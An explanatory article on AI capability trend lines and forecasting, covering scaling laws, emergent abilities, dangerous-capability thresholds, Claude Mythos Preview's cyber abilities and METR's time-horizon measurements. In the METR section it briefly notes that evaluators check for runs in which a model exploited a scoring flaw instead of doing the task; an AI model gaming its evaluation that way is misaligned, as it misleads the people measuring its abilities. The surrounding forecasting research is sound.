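# Trend lines in frontier AI capability, and whether the rise in dangerous capabilities was predictable

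## The claim and how it can be tested

A trend line in AI capability is a curve that researchers fit to AI models' test scores, arranged by release date, and extend to later dates. Researchers draw such lines for mathematics, programming, hacking and other skills. Some of these skills are dangerous, so the lines bear on whether governments, companies and the public could have known in advance when AI systems would become able to help someone do serious harm.

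The question became pressing in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and gave only about 40 companies access to it. Finance ministers and central bankers were about to meet in Washington, where most expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt. They mostly talked about Mythos instead, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) quotes Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, describing waking up to learn that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs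 Over Anthropic's New AI* reports that the US Treasury secretary had already called in the heads of the largest American banks at short notice.

Other observers were more surprised by the astonishment than by the model. Miessler (2026), in *Mythos is Just the New Normal*, told readers to expect similar jumps every few months, or at least once or twice a year. The policy institute IAPS noted in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, and that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had brought a notable jump in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had been testing models since November 2023 and had already published two years of results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing, "We could see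 clearly where the exponential was going."

### Models, benchmarks and thresholds

Mythos is a general-purpose AI model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The group keeps changing, so a trend line for the frontier follows a succession of models, usually from different companies.

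Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The well-known benchmark MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests. When its makers introduced it in early 2021, the best model solved about 7% of the problems, while computer science students scored between 40% and 90%. The makers observed that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and concluded that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as bigger models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that five years later the strongest models were close to the maximum score on MATH-500, a selection of the same problems.

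A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines saturation as the loss of a benchmark's ability to reliably distinguish the top models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated if the gap between the best and median models' scores is less than 5% of the possible score range. On a test marked out of 100, a best score of 96 and a median of 92 would qualify. Saturation matters for trend lines because a curve of percentages has to flatten near 100 whether or not the models are still improving. Researchers who want a line that can keep rising therefore often use a measure with no fixed maximum, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human expert time) that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate.

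Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared its own results on fourteen benchmarks with those of HELM, an established public evaluation project. On four of them, the two sources ranked the same models differently. The models' outputs showed that scores on these four depended on whether a model had followed the required answer format. The average rank correlation with HELM was 0.25 for those four benchmarks and 0.74 for the other ten. A smooth trend line through scores on the four would therefore partly reflect how well models follow formatting instructions.

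A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as exploiting software flaws or guiding work on pathogens. A capability threshold is a level of such an ability that someone sets in advance as requiring stronger precautions. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls these levels tripwires and ties them to if-then commitments, under which a developer whose model has capability X must have protections Y in place or delay deployment. The proposed tripwires include the ability to guide someone without expert training through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage, and the ability to dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws. To qualify, a capability should carry a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more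 than $10 billion, if nobody takes precautions.

These thresholds already affect what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule out a capability is a looser standard than showing that a model has crossed the threshold, and anyone saying when a threshold was crossed has to choose which standard to use.

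### Four different claims

"It was all on the trend line" can mean at least four things:

1. The general ability of frontier models rose steadily.
2. A particular dangerous skill rose steadily, on a metric that already existed at the time.
3. Forecasters could have predicted the date at which models would cross a capability threshold.
4. Forecasters could have predicted the real-world harm that followed.

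Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. General capability can rise steadily while hacking ability jumps, because an average over many tests can hide a leap in one of them. Hacking itself may be too broad to track with a single trend line. Anthropic's announcement described a leap in both finding flaws and working out how to exploit them, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* warns against conflating the two, since a model could improve at one much faster than at the other.

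The condition that the metric already existed is easy to overlook. Researchers can build a new test today, run it on models from three years ago, and get a regular curve. The regularity would be real and would help predict what comes next, but nobody could have used that curve three years ago.

Predicting a threshold date also requires locating the threshold on the metric's scale. Karnofsky's tripwires use words such as "dramatically", which don't correspond to any hour or percentage on an existing chart. Karnofsky partly addresses this with the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. Even a model that passed might be unable to raise risk outside the laboratory. AISI has its own cyber trend line, but *How fast is autonomous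 AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. AISI adds that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold or how the skill will carry over to defended, real-world systems.

Harm is even harder to predict, because it depends on who gets access, what they want and how quickly defenders repair their systems. A month after the Mythos announcement, security practitioners quoted in CNA's *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* accepted that the model was a real technical advance but doubted that it would soon let attackers carry out operations they couldn't before. One researcher with early access said that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years", and that the real difficulty was checking and fixing them. But the article also says Google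 reported that a major cybercrime group had used AI to discover an unknown flaw and was planning to exploit it on a mass scale.

Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, draws a similar distinction outside cybersecurity. Hanania thinks people who predicted that AI would improve very fast have clearly been right, which makes it more puzzling that the economic upheaval they also predicted has not yet happened. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes part of this gap between capability and economic effect to the charts, because benchmark makers favour tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, and ordinary work is messier. Amodei's position is also more modest than the remark about the exponential suggests. In the same essay, Amodei concedes that in 2023 and 2024 the exact form of the risks, and how best to test for them, was "less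 clear".

### Doubling times

The word "exponential" has a precise meaning. A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The usual way to express the speed is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double, and the growth over any period follows from it:

growth factor = 2^(elapsed time / doubling time)

Suppose that models can complete tasks that take a human expert one hour. If that task length doubles every 8 months, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in a year, so a forecaster would expect models to complete tasks of a little under three hours. If it doubles every 4 months, it grows by a factor of 8, and the forecaster would expect tasks that take a full working day. After two years the factors are 8 and 64, and after three years about 23 and 512.

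Estimates can realistically differ by this much. AISI's own estimate for cyber tasks fell from 8 months to 4.7 months between November 2025 and February 2026, and the next models exceeded both trends.

Researchers usually plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 32 to 64. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter. This makes a change of pace easy to see, but it also makes large misses look small. A point one doubling above the line looks only slightly off, although the model can do tasks twice as long as predicted.

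The time a trend line takes to reach a given level is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time. Going from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks takes about 5.3 doublings, which is 43 months if the doubling time is eight months and 21 if it is four. The two forecasts of the time needed differ by a factor of two whatever the level, but their forecasts of the level on a given date differ by a larger factor the later the date. A forecaster can therefore be roughly right about when a level will be reached and badly wrong about the level on a given date. Uncertainty about which level is dangerous adds further error. If it turns out to be 160 hours instead of 40, reaching it takes two more doublings, or another 8 to 16 months.

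A few recent data points can change the slope of a trend line and every forecast based on it. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, considers what would happen if the time horizon doubled every month. Starting from 87 hours, seven doublings before the end of 2026 would give 11,136 hours, more than five years of full-time work. From the same start, a 4-month doubling time would give about 290 hours and an 8-month one about 160. The analysis presents monthly doubling as unlikely and stresses how little data supports any such extrapolation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that with an exponential, small changes in how fast things accelerate can dramatically change when they happen.

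### What makes a prediction count

A forecast can fail only if its author fixes the metric, the data and the method of extrapolation before anyone knows the outcome, gives a date and a range for the result, and lets someone score it afterwards. "AI will be much better at hacking soon" meets none of these conditions and will look correct after almost any year of progress. A forecast needs a range because a single number is nearly always wrong, but if the range is very wide, it will nearly always be right. The range also needs a probability. If a forecaster is 80% confident in each of many ranges, about a fifth of the results should fall outside them, so one miss proves little.

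Five researchers at the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in early 2025 with explicit metrics. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that they scored themselves in February 2026 and found that progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the pace they had expected. They moved their date for artificial general intelligence, AI that surpasses human cognitive performance across a meaningful range of tasks, to between 2029 and 2032. By late 2026 they were shortening their timelines again. Because they set the metrics in advance, outsiders can check the size and direction of the error and dispute how the researchers scored themselves.

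Where nobody recorded a forecast, researchers can run a backtest, in which they fit a method only to the data available at an earlier date and compare its forecast with what followed. A backtest is useful but weaker evidence than a recorded forecast, because the person choosing the method already knows the outcome and can unintentionally pick a starting year or curve that fits it.

Hindsight bias makes informal recollection even less reliable. People who know an outcome tend to judge that it was more predictable than it was, and to misremember what they expected. Miessler's post appeared eight days after the Mythos announcement, and Amodei's essay also came after it. Both may describe earlier expectations accurately, but only something Miessler or Amodei wrote beforehand could show that. Nine days before the announcement, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately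 telling senior US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. But this warning required no extrapolation, because Anthropic was describing a model it had already built.

The choice of metric leaves just as much room for error. If twenty unrelated charts each have a 5% chance of showing an impressive pattern by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64%. AI benchmarks are not unrelated, so the true figure would differ, but people who want to show a smooth trend and people who want to show a sudden jump are equally tempted to pick the chart that fits. Developers also choose which scores to publish. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without scores on MATH-500 or on MMLU, an older test on which several frontier models had passed 90%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* attributes much of this to saturation,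 but warns that a company may also leave out a score because of cost or positioning.

Even with the metric settled, whether a model broke the trend can depend on which models it is compared with. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Earlier Claude models scored lower on it than might be expected, but Mythos did not. In thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz compares Claude models only with one another and concludes that Mythos broke the trend, although the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had questioned whether the analysis was meaningful at all. On a chart of every developer's models, part of the same jump could be Claude catching up with the others.

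Surprise is weak evidence that the rise in dangerous capabilities was unpredictable. People may be surprised because they forecast something else or because they had not been thinking about the subject. Most of the policymakers who came to Washington with the Middle East and government debt in mind seem not to have been thinking about it. Their surprise is good evidence that they had not seen the charts, which matters a great deal for preparedness, but it cannot show that the charts were wrong. That would require a written forecast with a date and a numerical range, and an outcome outside that range.

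## Theory: why steady inputs can produce steady or sudden abilities

Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve the predictions. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss would be zero if p were always 1.

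### Scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law when developers add parameters, training text or computing power ("compute"). A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and some of these lines held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, as long as nothing else limited the model. For compute the exponent was about 0.05, so halving the loss would take 2^(1/0.05), or roughly a million, times as much compute.

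These laws relate loss to inputs and contain no dates. For loss to fall steadily from year to year, compute has to keep multiplying or developers have to keep getting more out of it. The trend over time can therefore bend when either speeds up, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, as a later section on company data describes.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that separates the inputs:

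L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the final pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because natural text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from a limited amount of training text. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, a and b from the training runs. Adding parameters shrinks only A/N^a, so if the amount of text stays fixed, the loss levels off at E + B/D^b.

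Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks and scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Anyone forecasting from compute alone would have missed this improvement, because both models used the same amount.

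### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. The first was of GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

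The other forecast was about a skill. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems, and OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve them, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The trick was to average the logarithm of the success rate over many problems:

−average of log(success rate) = α · C^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants. OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, so they are forecasts rather than backtests. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The published chart covers one group, for which the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

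But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. If a small model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, measuring its success rate is impractical, and without that rate there is no trend to extrapolate. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities often face this difficulty, because current models almost never complete the tasks people most want to forecast.

OpenAI also said that certain capabilities remained hard to predict. In one test, Hindsight Neglect, models must judge whether a bet was sensible given what the bettor knew, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did better.

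### Smooth averages and sudden skills

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a year before GPT-4, that large models have predictable loss but unpredictable specific abilities. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a language model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day. Their clearest example was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%.

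Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities could appear in the same way. They also pointed out that a model accepts any input, so its makers may not know about an ability until someone asks for it. A trend line can't include a skill that nobody has measured. Amodei, an author of both the Ganguli paper and the original scaling-law paper, wrote in 2026 that the direction of the exponential had been clear. That is compatible with the Ganguli paper's warning if he meant general ability.

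In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples, including Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the suggested redesign, using about eight times as much compute.

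Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is n tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of earning the point is p^n. As p rises smoothly, the score stays near zero for a long time and shoots up at the end. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general case as A = P(Z > τ), where Z is a continuous measure of how well the model did and τ is the pass mark. Even if Z improves gradually, A, the share of attempts above τ, can change abruptly.

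To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by how many tokens were wrong, and the jumps disappeared. They also gave the models many more problems and found that the small models had been doing better than chance, at rates too low for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

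Wei and colleagues had already raised part of this objection. On six tasks, they found that models were assigning more probability to the right answer while accuracy was still close to chance. They added that this did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would start to rise, which is still a good reply. The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since someone defending a bank cares whether the attacker got in. A smoother score is useful only if researchers know how to convert it into the chance that the attacker gets in. Such conversions are difficult even for multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the problem to the probability that models place on the wrong options, which a forecaster also has to predict.

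Some jumps also remain under better scoring. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. At some sizes the models split into two clusters, those that had learned to add long numbers and those that had not, with few in between. The clusters remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. They saw the same split when they partly reset a half-billion-parameter language model and retrained it 80 times on a mixture that included MMLU questions.

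In these experiments, the probability of learning the skill rose gradually with model size, but each model mostly either had the skill or didn't. A company that trains one frontier model at enormous cost sees only one outcome, so it could know that the odds were improving and still be surprised by the result.

### Forecasting a particular task

Since then, much of the research has focused on predicting scores on particular tasks, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, performance was noisy, moved in the wrong direction, showed no trend or jumped. Results also depended on the experimental set-up. Scores on one commonsense test followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but went up and down in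 another's, although both groups used several of the same training datasets.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got better results at Apple by fitting accuracy directly to compute, without using loss. They predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, with an average error of about two percentage points. This is impressive accuracy, though for a fairly short extrapolation. They also kept the ratio of training text to parameters fixed, and used only models that scored at least five points above chance. The method therefore works only once a skill is visible, so it can't forecast when the skill will appear.

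Another approach is to measure whether a model recognises a good solution before it can produce one. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had models read expert solutions and recorded how well they predicted each token. When used to forecast accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute, this method had roughly half the error of existing methods. When used to rank 18 models from different families on difficult reasoning tests, it had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' true scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text.

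That low figure for loss doesn't contradict the scaling laws. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they learned from the same data. Rival companies use different data, so equal loss may not mean equal capabilities on a frontier trend line that combines their models. *Small-Scale Experiments* also concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularities in task performance but don't eliminate them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, similarly accepts that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence, but cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics and inside models during training.

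The scoring critique therefore holds for many of the famous examples, but not in general. Researchers can now forecast some scores quite well when they control the training recipe and have a suitable test. They have not shown they can do this for an arbitrary skill or across companies.

### An attack in 32 steps

The scoring argument also applies to tasks that really do consist of many steps. Suppose an attack on a computer network has 32 steps, and a model completes each with probability p. If the steps are independent and a single failure ends the attack, the chance of completing it is p^32.

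| Success rate per step | Whole attack, no retries | Whole attack, one retry per step | Average steps completed before first failure, no retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 72% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 15.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | 27.2 |

Without retries, raising the success rate of each step from 80% to 81% adds about 0.04 percentage points to the chance of completing the attack, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 20 points. Both changes make the model only slightly more reliable, but only the second would appear on a chart of completed attacks, as a sudden jump.

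Independence means that success or failure at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that even the tokens in their arithmetic problems are not independent, and the steps of an attack are unlikely to be either. A model might understand one type of network thoroughly and another not at all. If it completed every step on 95% of networks and none on the others, its average success rate per step would be 95%, and it would complete 95% of attacks rather than the 19% expected if the steps were independent.

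Uneven difficulty can instead make the true chance of success lower than the formula suggests. If 31 steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time, the average is about 97%, for which the formula gives a 39% chance of completing the attack. The true chance is under 10%. A breakthrough on the difficult step would raise it sharply, but progress on the other 31 would barely change it.

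Error recovery makes an even bigger difference. With one independent retry at each step, a model with an 80% success rate fails a step only if it fails twice, so its effective rate is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Its chance of completing the attack rises from 0.08% to 27%. A retry likewise raises a 90% success rate to 99%. Learning to notice and fix mistakes could therefore cause a jump in completed attacks with no improvement in first attempts. These figures overstate the benefit of retrying, because a model may repeat the mistake that made it fail, and on a defended network the failure may alert someone. A later section covers tests on cyber ranges, which measure actual attempts instead of relying on these assumptions.

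### Gradual ability and sudden danger

Many people who worry about AI argue that it could become dangerous suddenly even if its underlying ability grows gradually. The danger depends on whether a model can complete the attack or outwit the people trying to stop it, and a model can go from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding within a narrow range of ability. The table supports the logic of this argument but doesn't show how long the change takes.

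Suppose the failure rate per step starts at 20% and halves every eight months. The chance of completing the 32-step attack without retries would be 3% after eight months, 19% after 16, 44% after 24 and 67% after 32. If the failure rate halved every four months, the same rise would take 16 months. Either pace would be alarmingly fast for a government writing regulations, but someone testing a new model every few months would see the success rate rising.

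A system crosses a performance threshold suddenly only if its performance rises steeply with skill or its skill improves quickly. In chess, for example, the standard Elo rating system gives a player rated d points above an opponent an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a point. A computer therefore has to gain about 760 points to go from an expected score of 10% against a grandmaster to one of 90%. That takes about 15 years at 50 points a year and less than four at 200.

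A steep curve can still look like a jump to testers who see only a few widely spaced models. The addition results for GPT-3 have no point between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so it's impossible to tell from them whether the ability jumped or climbed rapidly. A capability may also become dangerous while its success rate looks low. An attacker who tries 100 separate targets, with an independent 3.4% chance at each, has about a 97% chance of getting into at least one. A chart that uses 50% success as the threshold for danger would therefore date the threat too late.

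The usual reply is that people could detect progress earlier by tracking intermediate metrics. In the table, a model whose success rate per step rises from 80% to 90% still completes only 3% of attacks, but the average number of steps it completes before failing more than doubles, from 4.0 to 8.7. Anyone plotting that average would see the improvement long before attacks began to succeed.

The best experimental support for this reply comes from *Hinted Scaling Laws*, in which van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure a trend in models that score near zero. They give each model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and vary the amount of help. Accuracy rises smoothly with the help and with the model's size, so they fit one formula to both and then set the help to zero. Using models with at most a thousandth of the compute,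 they predicted a larger model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to within three percentage points. The true score was 25.9%, and the standard method's prediction was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

van Adrichem and colleagues say that forecasts of this type could help safety teams anticipate dangerous capabilities. They tested the method on mathematics and general knowledge, though, where answers are short and worked solutions are easy to obtain. Two of their three forms of hinting require a reference solution, which for a weapon or a cyberattack would itself be dangerous to write down. They also compared models within families, while the frontier moves between companies and recipes.

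Changes inside a model may also warn that an ability is about to appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. One internal component formed before the models learned to continue repeated patterns, and its timing predicted when each model would acquire the skill, typically about 15% of the training run in advance. But in an artificial language designed to make the method fail, the component also appeared in all ten models that Howe had prevented from acquiring the skill. A rule that combined several internal signs avoided these false alarms. Howe limits the claim to small models and to skills whose internal precursors researchers already know.

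An intermediate metric can also be falsely reassuring. If the one difficult step in an attack is the twentieth, a model that can do every other step will complete 19 and stop. Scores may stay near 19 for several model generations, then jump to 32 when a new model can do step 20. Testers can guard against this by starting some attempts at step 21, but they have to know which step is blocking the model.

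## The length of tasks AI can complete

A metric can give early warning only if it registers progress in weak models and keeps rising in strong ones. The best-known attempt at such a metric is the time horizon, which rates a model by the length of task it can complete. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and the resulting chart is probably the most famous in AI.

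### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR needs tasks of very different lengths. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) breaks down the 170 tasks in the first version of its task set by source: 66 single-step tasks lasting 1 to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks from a collection called HCAST lasting from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven AI research problems from a collection called RE-Bench lasting at least eight hours. One task that takes people about eight hours is to speed up a Python program for testing trades by writing code for graphics chips, without breaking any of the program's functions (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A computer can mark every task.

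METR then pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. When it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

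Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The model attempts each task six times independently, with limits on time and the amount of text. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

METR now has a human time and a success rate for each task, and it fits a logistic curve through them, using the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as:

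P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%), and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). In the original results, 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, a model with a 50-minute horizon has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a human ten minutes and a 20% chance of completing one that takes a little over four hours.

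The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fit a straight line through the models that led the field when they came out. The slope gives the doubling time.

The time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, though people often misread it as how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less time. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks close to its 50% horizon. METR tested GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours. The model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and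 had mixed results on the rest.

### The seven-month line and its revision

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. METR calculated that if the trend continued and carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

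METR has since revised many of the estimates. The table below uses its January 2026 revision where available, and otherwise uses figures from Lee and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | |
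| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR published its first time-horizon chart in March 2025, two years after GPT-4 came out, so the early part of this record was reconstructed after the fact. Only models released since then can test whether the trend line predicts new results, and a later section compares those models with the line.

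The revision, called Time Horizon 1.1, also changed the slope. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228, and increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It re-estimated 14 of the original 33 models and kept the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

| Models included | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
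|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time over the whole period hardly changed, but the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower than before, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were 55% and 11% higher. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend line steeper, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

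Both versions show a shorter doubling time for later starting years, which suggests that progress sped up. METR had said in March 2025 that the trend may have accelerated in 2024. But when it left out the shortest tasks, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period, so a reader at the time had good reason to use the seven-month figure. Going from 50-minute tasks to tasks that take a working month (167 hours) requires about 7.6 doublings. Counting from March 2025, AI would reach that length in the second half of 2029 at the seven-month pace, or around the end of 2027 at the 131-day pace.

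Some of the apparent speed-up may come from measuring tasks by how long they take humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. A model can therefore move from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, in 2023 and 2024, which would make growth in those years look faster than the underlying improvement.

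This can't be the whole explanation, because the rapid growth continued after models had passed the range of task lengths where gains came easily. Between o1 and GPT-5, the time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 3.6 hours in eight months, doubling roughly every three and a half months. This compares only two models, but later models show no return to doubling every seven months.

### The ceiling of the measurement

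To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and others that it usually fails. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough for models to fail. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. When a model solves almost every task, its estimated time horizon becomes extremely uncertain because the data set almost no upper limit on it, whereas a percentage score would level off.

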